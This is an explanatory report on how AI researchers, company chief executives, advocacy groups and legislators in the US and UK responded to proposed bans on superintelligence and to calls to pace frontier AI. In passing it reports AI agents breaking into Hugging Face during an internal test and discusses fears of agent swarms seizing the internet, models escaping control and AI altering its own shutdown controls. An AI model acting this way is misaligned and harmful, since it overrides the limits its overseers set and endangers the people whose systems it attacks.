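Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026. He had spent three years training models, the last four months at Anthropic and the rest at OpenAI. He wrote in a post on X that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The post had more than 115 million views within days. Fortune (2026) attributed its reach partly to the Hugging Face break-in, which had given the public a concrete example of AI going wrong.

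Coxon objected to the pressure under which companies do their safety work. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he argued that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such capabilities, but he did not claim that the safety work was fake. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but expected that a company under pressure to race would have to "cut corners".

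Coxon did not ask for a ban. His post ended by asking other researchers to consider whether to keep their heads down or "call for different conditions", according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). He later said that recent incidents could make it more realistic for the leading US companies to agree on their pace, and that a temporary halt to improving capabilities might be necessary in extreme circumstances, according to Open Magazine's *AI could kill us all*. Sanders nevertheless cited Coxon's warning as the reason he would "soon be introducing legislation to ban superintelligence", and Casar called on Congress to pass it, Common Dreams reported.

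Two of Coxon's colleagues supported his account of the danger but kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He also said that more senior employees were more concerned, though this is an insider's impression and not a measurement.

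Marks said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and the fear that less responsible competitors will get ahead. That is a reason to favour a rule that binds every developer, but a pause or a licensing system would bind them just as well as a ban. Neither Hubinger nor Marks chose among these three options in these statements.

Others who spoke out that month had different concerns. Jason Wolfe, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that no company or country could solve the problem "in isolation", according to Common Dreams. Jonathan Richard Schwarz said he had left Google DeepMind after seven years, and turned down other AI companies, because of the concentration of power in these labs. That concern does not clearly support a ban. Luke Drago of the AI company Thinking Machines, who signed the pacing letter, warned that many proposals for a slowdown or pause would themselves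 concentrate control of AI.

By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) reported that he called the company's culture "broken". He was criticizing how OpenAI works, which could lead to better management as easily as to new laws. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

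Anonymous employees made the demand closest to a halt. On 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others said training should stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The US bill would rule this out for any model it bans, since the ban covers internal use. Stopping training would go further than the pacing letter, but employees who want their own company to stop do not necessarily want Congress to make it a crime to continue.

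### The costs of speaking out

Signing the pacing letter carried less risk than most public criticism of an employer, because OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it and Anthropic's chief executive signed it. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter, withheld their names. Some may value their privacy, but others may have feared consequences even for supporting an approved message. Endorsing the US bill is a bigger step, because the bill would halt much of an employer's work and expose colleagues who continued it to prison. The small number of public endorsements is therefore weak evidence that staff oppose a ban.

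Employees also have money at stake. In September Anthropic was reportedly seeking a stock market listing that could value it at close to $2 trillion, and OpenAI was preparing one at more than $1 trillion. A ban on the companies' most ambitious product would probably reduce the value of their shares, so employees who own shares and endorse a ban are arguing against their own financial interest. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have become his to keep. He still holds shares in OpenAI, but they would probably lose value if governments acted on his warning, so they give him no reason to exaggerate.

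The money is also relevant to the suspicion that talk of extinction is marketing, meant to make the technology sound powerful. Coxon denied this in his post. The suspicion is least plausible for people who endorse the bill, because the bill would outlaw the product they would be advertising. It is more plausible for those who signed the pacing letter, since rules that slow everyone could protect the companies already ahead. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his signature "a bit of a conflicted endorsement" because he opposes regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

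In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote that "broad confidentiality agreements" prevented them from voicing their concerns to anyone but the companies, according to The Hill. Six of the 13 signed anonymously.

A dispute at OpenAI may have made staff more cautious since then. On 9 October 2026 the company announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI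 models. He said talking to METR was part of his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

All three had signed the pacing letter under their own names, but so had hundreds of their colleagues, so their signatures are unlikely to explain the dismissals. The three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the case had discouraged open disagreement on safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is correct, because other employees cannot see the evidence and may decide that contact with outsiders is dangerous. Any such effect cannot explain why so few employees publicly endorsed the US bill in September, before the dismissals, but it could make later silence harder to interpret. However, the Axios report in November suggests that some staff were still willing to talk to journalists anonymously.

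The workforce is also self-selected. People who think that nobody should build superintelligence have a reason not to join a company that is trying to, and those who come to that view later may leave. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio encouraged them to do so in a post called *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). Hubinger has decided to stay, judging that people who take the risk seriously can do more good inside. If many employees followed Bengio's advice, opinion within the companies would appear to move against a ban even if nobody had changed their mind.

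## What have the AI companies and their chief executives said?

The chief executives of the leading AI companies have not supported a ban on superintelligence. Several say that AI could endanger humanity and that they would accept slower development if their competitors also slowed down. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has set out this position in the most detail, and he rejects both a pause and a ban.

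Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, which required nothing of the companies. None of them signed the October 2025 call for a prohibition, and neither did Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI or Elon Musk of xAI. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had also not signed an appeal for binding global safeguards a month earlier, according to The Hans India's *World Leaders and AI Pioneers Urge UN*, although the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba did. Both 2025 texts asked governments to restrict what companies may build.

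### Anthropic

Amodei became more willing to slow down during 2026. In his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he criticised people who, when worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, had "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them". By June he wanted binding law, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he complained that legislation moves far more slowly than AI. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he asked for mandatory tests of whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, escape control, or automate AI research, and thought stricter rules might become necessary later.

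On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His first reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. His second was the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

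His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "unchecked" progress. Amodei says some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support.
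3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei adds that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Models then were too weak to deceive people or act coherently, so studying them for alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models show the relevant failures, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. This explains why he objected to a pause then but wants to slow down now. Supporters of a ban could reply that if a year of delay is so valuable, he needs a separate reason for not wanting more.

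He gave some reasons on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes that people can build AI safely. He adds in brackets, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The essay proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The speed limit is the closest to the proposed bans because it targets the same automated AI research as the British bill, but it would slow that research rather than forbid it.

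Anthropic also acted on its own, delaying pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the delay, and the company moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing the frontier to safety work (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*), though he had written in September that alignment research could use one or two years.

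### OpenAI

Altman replied to the September essay within hours. He agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit independent evaluators too, according to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026). When Amodei published the second essay, OpenAI again joined the call for guardrails (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

Altman describes the competition differently from Amodei. He told the United Nations Security Council in September that OpenAI did not consider itself in a race that prevented it from slowing down, and that it had slowed down unilaterally before and would do so again. The employees' letter on pacing, which OpenAI endorsed, is based on the premise that competition discourages any company from slowing down alone. If that premise is correct, Altman's promise will be hard to keep when a competitor is close behind.

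### Google DeepMind

In January 2026, Hassabis indicated to Bloomberg at the World Economic Forum in Davos that he would support a pause if every other company and country also stopped. On a panel with Amodei that week, he said that a somewhat slower pace would help society adapt but would require coordination. Amodei said he would prefer Hassabis's longer timeline to his own.

In the five weeks to mid-July, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei each published proposals for regulating frontier AI, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described as remarkably similar. Hassabis also agreed with Amodei's September essay, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026). His answer in Davos about a pause that every country joins does not commit him to supporting the US bill, which binds only American developers.

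### Meta

Zuckerberg argued in an August 2026 essay that the best way to avoid the dangers of superintelligence was to "distribute it widely and give every person the ability to direct it", according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*. Wide distribution addresses the fear that one company or government will control the technology and dominate everyone else. If millions of people have comparable systems, each can use theirs to resist the others.

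The argument for wide access is much weaker against loss of control, because it assumes that people can direct a superintelligence. If they cannot, distributing it widely creates more systems that nobody controls. It also makes mistakes harder to correct, since a company can withdraw a model from its own servers but cannot recall copies that other people hold. Even if people can control the systems, wide access helps only if defence is about as easy as attack. For example, someone using AI to design a virus needs to succeed only once, and other people would then need vaccines in time to protect themselves.

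Of the chief executives' positions, Zuckerberg's is the hardest to reconcile with the US bill, which would ban people from even possessing a superintelligence.

### Microsoft and xAI

Suleyman wrote in November 2025 that Microsoft was pursuing a "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable systems that work within limits and leave people in control. The following month he told Bloomberg that the company would stop developing any system that might escape its control. In June 2026 he joined Altman and Amodei in asking Congress for stronger safeguards against AI-assisted bioweapons, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*. Microsoft's aim resembles the controllable AI that signatories of the 2025 statement would eventually allow, but the company does not propose to wait for scientific consensus or public consent.

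Musk's full response to Amodei's September essay was "Dario is right." It does not describe any commitment by xAI, so it is weak evidence of the company's policy. In 2023, Musk signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause, and he launched xAI later that year. Grech complained on 17 September that neither Musk nor Altman had defended the pacing proposal after President Trump attacked it. Altman defended it at the United Nations six days later.

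### The appeal to the United Nations and the White House accord

Altman and Amodei addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September, the day that Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. Altman warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI", and Amodei said that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole. They asked for much narrower measures than a ban. Amodei wanted countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026). Altman asked for international standards, fast and accurate reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing them (ABC News, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*, 2026).

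Ed Miliband, the British Foreign Secretary, said that governments could not ignore the executives "because they are right". The US opposed the rules its companies were asking for. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with new global governance.

Less than a week later, on 29 September, Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence at the White House. Its terms include internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord contains no prohibition. Trump was using "Super Intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*.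 Amodei has welcomed the accord because it advocates steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

The accord is not legally binding, according to Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. For the time being, the accord left most of the decisions to the companies that signed it, including those that had told the United Nations they could not be left to decide the guardrails themselves.

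### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had also been circulating a confidential draft AI bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

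The word "imminent" matters most. If testers found that a model could probably help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, the government could show that the risk was serious. But it might struggle to show that a catastrophe was about to happen, particularly before anyone outside the company had used the model. The draft also puts the burden of proof on the government, whereas the US bill's charter system and the 2025 statement would put it on developers.

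The draft was much more cautious than Amodei's public position. In June he had said that government should be able to block dangerous AI, without the draft's emphasis on imminence. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from his November essay in which he wrote that a federal law should mainly be a floor and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Anthropic said the draft's wording on state law was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, Amodei has since said that some congressional offices had asked for legislative text, that his team exceeded its task and made mistakes, and that he had not read the document himself. If so, the draft is weak evidence of what Amodei personally wants, though better evidence of what Anthropic's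 policy staff were prepared to offer Congress.

### Did the companies break promises to halt?

Sanders and Casar say that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to stop if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, none of them has "taken meaningful steps to back up these words". The companies did make such promises in their own safety policies, but the promises are narrower than the sponsors suggest.

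In its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing any model that reached a "critical" threshold if the company could not reduce the risk. To reach that threshold, a model must make possible a catastrophe, through cyberattacks or chemical or biological weapons, that people could not otherwise cause. The promise would not apply to a model that escaped human control unless it also met this test.

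OpenAI promised in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* to halt further development of a model with "Critical" capability, its highest category, until it had specified adequate safeguards. The framework covers biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI's ability to improve itself. It also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change and judges that the overall risk of severe harm will not rise meaningfully.

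Anthropic made the broadest of the three promises. In its 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it said it would pause whenever it could build larger models but could not yet follow the safety procedures those models required. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to stop on its own, as Time reported in *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. Under the new version, it would consider a delay if it believed both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that stopping while competitors carried on would not help anyone.

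To prove that a company broke its promise, the sponsors would have to identify a model that crossed that company's threshold while the promise was in force. They cite alarming incidents in their press release but identify no such model. The July break-in shows that OpenAI's agents had dangerous hacking skills and that the company's monitoring was poor, but not that OpenAI had classified them as Critical and carried on. The sponsors have a stronger case against the design of these policies, because each company decides whether its own model has reached the threshold and can rewrite the policy before it does. The fair criticism of Anthropic is that it rewrote its policy and withdrew its promise, which the sponsors do not mention in their release.

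The companies have taken some action since the release came out on 3 September. Anthropic's delay is a meaningful step by most standards, but it came almost three months later, and Amodei did not attribute it to a threshold in the policy.

### What the companies say must happen first

| Company | Position on slowing down | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Slow down, but neither stop nor pause | Some steps taken alone; the rest need other companies and governments |
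| OpenAI | Agrees with pacing | Will slow down alone if it sees a threat; wants international standards |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis open to a full pause | Every company and country takes part |
| Meta | Prefers wide distribution | Would stop only for a model past its own critical threshold |
| Microsoft | Build only superintelligence that people control | Would stop if a system might run away |
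| xAI | Musk agreed with Amodei | None stated |

There are two kinds of condition here, one about danger and one about competitors. A company can meet the first on its own by deciding that its next model is too risky, but meeting the second depends on other companies.

The argument for the second kind of condition is that a company that stops alone loses its lead while AI advances at nearly the same rate, so it gives up a lot for little benefit to the world. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is". But if every company promises to slow down only if the others do, and they all mean it, they could all slow down tomorrow or could equally well carry on while waiting for one another, so something else has to get them to act.

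Competitors who privately agree to hold back their products risk breaking competition law, which is presumably part of what Amodei means by legal difficulty. Legislation avoids this problem because it binds everyone at once. The US bill would therefore meet the companies' condition as far as American competitors are concerned, and anyone whose only objection was that those competitors would carry on should find it easier to support. Meeting the rest of the condition depends on whether foreign rivals would stop too.

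Amodei's reasons in the November essay do not all support the same conclusion. He would have less reason to worry about authoritarian states if a treaty bound them. Evidence could weaken his confidence that people can build AI safely, and he says that Anthropic would stop if it did. The benefits of AI are a strong reason against a permanent ban but a weaker one against a pause, which would only delay most of them, though people who died in the meantime would never receive them.

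Zvi Mowshowitz also questions whether Anthropic needs to stay in the lead. Amodei defends his company's position as part of a "race to the top", in which competitors copy a successful company's safety practices. He concedes that a company behind the leader can also have this effect, though a weaker one. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence and drawing others into the race. He argues that if the safety benefits are available from second place, Anthropic could slow down by more than six weeks without giving up the strategy.

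Government support is the condition the companies control least. Trump told the United Nations that the US "rejects" global regulation of AI. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and their leaders want to legislate, but they may face opposition from the White House. Amodei's proposals have also had an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

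### Sincere alarm or self-interest?

Many critics suspect that the warnings are self-interested. Trent calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department and says that "frontier" functions "like a moat", meaning that rules on the most advanced models would protect the companies that already have them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political scientist Dave Karpf allows that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and describing a potential market of $30 trillion. In his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay the share sale.

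AI companies have commercial reasons to want a slower race. A rule that every competitor had to follow would save each company money and preserve the leader's position. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions to build the biggest model may not be the best pitch to investors. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, thinks the call for pacing may be sincere, but that pacing would also give the companies time to deal with problems that rapid progress has created for them. Amodei says that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

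The companies' behaviour gives the critics some support. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models within about a week of calling for a slower pace. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose when it announced that it would delay its next model. If investors had expected the delay to be expensive, the price should have fallen. However, a single day's movement can have many causes, and buyers may have liked that the company seemed careful.

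There is also good evidence that Amodei is sincere. He was working on AI risk in 2016, years before Anthropic existed. After his September essay, the president publicly attacked him and called the essay's premise a "sick conspiracy". A company that depends on government goodwill would not choose that kind of publicity. Some of his proposals would also burden Anthropic. He wants outsiders to work inside the company and be able to report its incidents, and he opposes any weakening of people's ability to sue AI companies for harm. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally ask for protection from lawsuits in exchange for accepting new rules.

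The marketing explanation also fits some statements better than others. A warning that AI is powerful enough to be dangerous may attract investors. It is harder to see how a company benefits commercially from telling them that its methods for controlling its product are falling behind, or that Congress should limit how fast it can improve that product. But the executives have not asked for a rule that would forbid the product altogether, which could suit both a sincere believer in Amodei's argument and a cynical owner of Anthropic shares. The two would recommend different policies if a rule threatened the company's lead, for example by holding back the strongest models while weaker competitors caught up.

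Amodei compares his embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf's main objection, which does not depend on the motive, is that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties. METR, the evaluator that Amodei names, can report what it finds but cannot order Anthropic to stop.

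## Why do some who fear superintelligence stop short of backing a ban?

When Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Brendan Steinhauser said they "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously and pushing Congress to act". Steinhauser runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI. But he did not endorse the ban, and said "a more measured approach is necessary to get this right", Roll Call reported.

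Other policy groups and politicians have taken similar positions. Some think that no government should permanently forbid a technology, some doubt that a ban could pass, and some object to the drafting. Better drafting could win over the last group but not the first. Steinhauser's statement does not make clear which objection he holds, though "to get this right" suggests that he is worried about the bill's design. Three weeks earlier he had called on President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to reach an "enforceable, verifiable" deal on AI, so he does not seem to oppose strict limits as such.

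### The coalition letter to the Senate

On 16 September 2026, a week before the bill's introduction, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to Senate leaders John Thune and Chuck Schumer. They warned that frontier systems carry a serious risk of catastrophe and could plausibly threaten humanity's existence. They asked for binding safety standards set by the government instead of the companies, mandatory audits by independent evaluators, and a federal law that would let states add stricter rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), one of the signatories, has posted the letter.

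The signatories include AI safety organisations such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode AI, consumer and civic groups such as Consumer Reports and Common Cause, and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They did not ask for a ban, a pause or a compute threshold.

But the Future of Life Institute also signed the letter, less than a year after launching its call for a prohibition. So did Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had argued publicly for a ban in April. The signatories called their demands "the minimum threshold" for a federal law. Someone can ask for a minimum while wanting more, so a signature is not evidence of opposition to a ban. The Alliance for Secure AI signed too, and the same demands may be much closer to all it wants from Congress.

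Binding standards could also act as a ban in practice. If the government required every developer to prove that it could reliably shut its model down, and nobody knew how to prove this for a superintelligence, building one would be illegal until somebody worked it out. The scientific condition in the 2025 statement would have much the same effect. The main difference is that officials could relax a standard without asking whether the public agreed.

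### Narrower measures in Congress

Senators were already negotiating a law when the coalition wrote to them. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Thune was in talks with Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws, which is probably why the coalition devoted so much of its letter to protecting those laws.

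The government could use a power to block releases only when a company was about to release a model. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so there would have been no release to block. The coalition's letter handles this problem better because its signatories want evaluators to examine models before companies use them internally, as well as before they sell them.

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, is as alarmed as many supporters of a ban. "There's actually a civilizational extinction risk," he told CNBC in September. Yet the bill he announced, the Human Control Over AI Act, relies mainly on licences. A new federal agency would license the training and deployment of frontier models, and independent auditors inside every frontier company would report to it (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). Companies would need extensive liability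 insurance before releasing a model.

Khanna's bill would ban building models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own objectives or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards existed and the agency approved the work. Employees would face criminal penalties for disabling safeguards or knowingly deploying an unauthorised system, whereas the penalties in the Sanders bill also cover recklessness. The two bills differ most over a superintelligence that people could control. A company could in principle get a licence for one from Khanna's agency, but Sanders and Casar would keep it illegal.

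Khanna said he had based his bill on talks with safety non-profits, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rather than on requests from AI executives. The institute's leaders want a much broader ban than his, so their advice does not mean they endorse the bill.

Casar has since proposed something narrower than his own bill. On 6 November he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on X. The day before, METR had published its estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be "a really important priority" in the new Congress, according to Reason. He described it as a rule to apply until people had better control of the situation, unlike the permanent ban in his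 Act.

A ban on recursive self-improvement would cover less than a ban on superintelligence, but it might affect companies sooner, because AI already does part of the work of improving AI, while nobody has built a superintelligence. The short bill would block the main route to superintelligence if developers need AI to design its own successors, but not if human researchers could get there with larger computers and better ideas of their own.

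The mildest proposal is the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, from the Democrat George Whitesides and the Republican Pat Harrigan. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, track AI's ability to improve itself. Whitesides's office presents the bill as a response to the employees' letter on pacing. Harrigan wants the agency to understand self-improvement "before the technology outruns our ability to measure it", according to the same office. Monitoring would not stop anybody, but officials could hardly enforce Casar's or Khanna's rule without it.

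### Why the British government refused

In December 2025 Kanishka Narayan, then a junior British minister, wrote that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a copy of the parliamentary record. In February 2026 another minister, Lord Leong, told the House of Lords that some experts expected AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

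The government nevertheless refused to support Sobel's bill on the day he presented it, saying it was not the "right approach". Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government was still "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks.

Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to change course, support the bill and build "a coalition of the willing" for an international agreement. ControlAI, which wrote the bill, published the letter. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that 15 former ministers signed, along with Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The signatories came from several parties and included John McDonnell, from the left of Labour, and Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative minister.

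Narayan, by then AI minister with a seat in the Cabinet, gave fuller reasons at the Labour Party conference. He said Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He therefore saw no point in "a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to Breese (2026) in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

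Both halves of this argument that a ban is unnecessary are weak. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Tech Policy Press that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law".

Copyright law protects authors, but it lets developers train on material they own or have licensed. If developers use other people's work without permission, the owners can sue, but the developers are unlikely to have committed a crime. The shortage of data centres would no longer limit developers if someone built enough of them.

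If Narayan were right, Britain would also lose very little from a ban on superintelligence, since it would forbid something nobody there could do. The losses would come from the bill's separate ban on automated AI research, which could affect laboratories in Britain long before anyone there could build a superintelligence. Narayan's argument does not cover that part of the bill.

In the same week that it rejected the ban, the government turned down Sobel's amendment to a cybersecurity bill, which would have created a "kill switch", a legal power to shut off dangerous AI in an emergency. The government argued that blocking a model inside Britain would do little if it remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report. The same reasoning would count against a purely domestic ban. PoliticsHome's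 *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026) reports that by October Narayan was complaining of too much "doomerism" in Westminster and asking for a middle ground between that and "boomerism".

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised a middle course, with binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models. The government had not introduced a bill to do this by mid-October 2026, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026). The Crime and Policing Act 2026 had given ministers powers to make some AI safety rules, mainly against illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used them.

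Two parliamentary committees have called for stronger AI regulation. On 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Sobel chairs, called for a new AI law and an oversight body with real powers (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in British AI safety rules, including the lack of any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment, and recommended closing them all. The committee noted that the AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, is not a regulator and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation.

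The committee's members, from three parties, also listed insufficient controls on training and on models that companies use internally. They suggested five approaches that might work together, including a legal duty to prevent harm, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international convention. None is a general ban on building superintelligence. A state with these powers could stop a particular dangerous model, but only after recognising the danger.

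### Is a permanent ban wrong in principle?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, opposed the US bill on the day Sanders and Casar announced it. He rejects a permanent ban that the United States imposes alone, but in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026) he accepts that the world may need a temporary pause, perhaps for several years, until people have much better ideas about regulation and alignment. He also wants a federal AI agency, as he told the Senate in 2023.

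Marcus shared a post that exaggerated the bill's scope, claiming it would pause all AI development in the United States when the sponsors proposed to pause only advanced AI. His objection to permanence still applies, because the ban on superintelligence would have no end date.

Supporters of a ban can reply that Congress can repeal any law, and that a conditional prohibition like the one in the 2025 statement avoids the problem altogether. A pause until researchers had solved alignment would be close to the statement's scientific condition, so Marcus and the signatories would then disagree mainly about whether the public should also have to consent.

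Sobel has a more direct answer to people who prefer licences. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, he argues that nobody will control a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods. If he is right, a regulator would have no safe version to license. He cites Geoffrey Irving, until recently chief scientist at the AI Security Institute, who said the best plan was not to build superintelligent AI yet. Irving's "yet" is at least as consistent with a temporary ban as with the indefinite one in Sobel's bill. A licensing system could also have the same effect as a ban if the regulator refused every application, but supporters of a ban have reason to worry that companies would press the regulator to approve one.

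### Could a ban pass?

Somebody who would vote for a ban may still put their effort into a weaker law that could pass. The coalition wrote to Senate leaders when the Senate was already negotiating a bill, which suggests it reasoned this way, although the signatories did not give that explanation. Casar was more open, saying that the short bill might attract Republican support. He will need some Republican votes even after Democrats take control of Congress in January, because overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of both houses.

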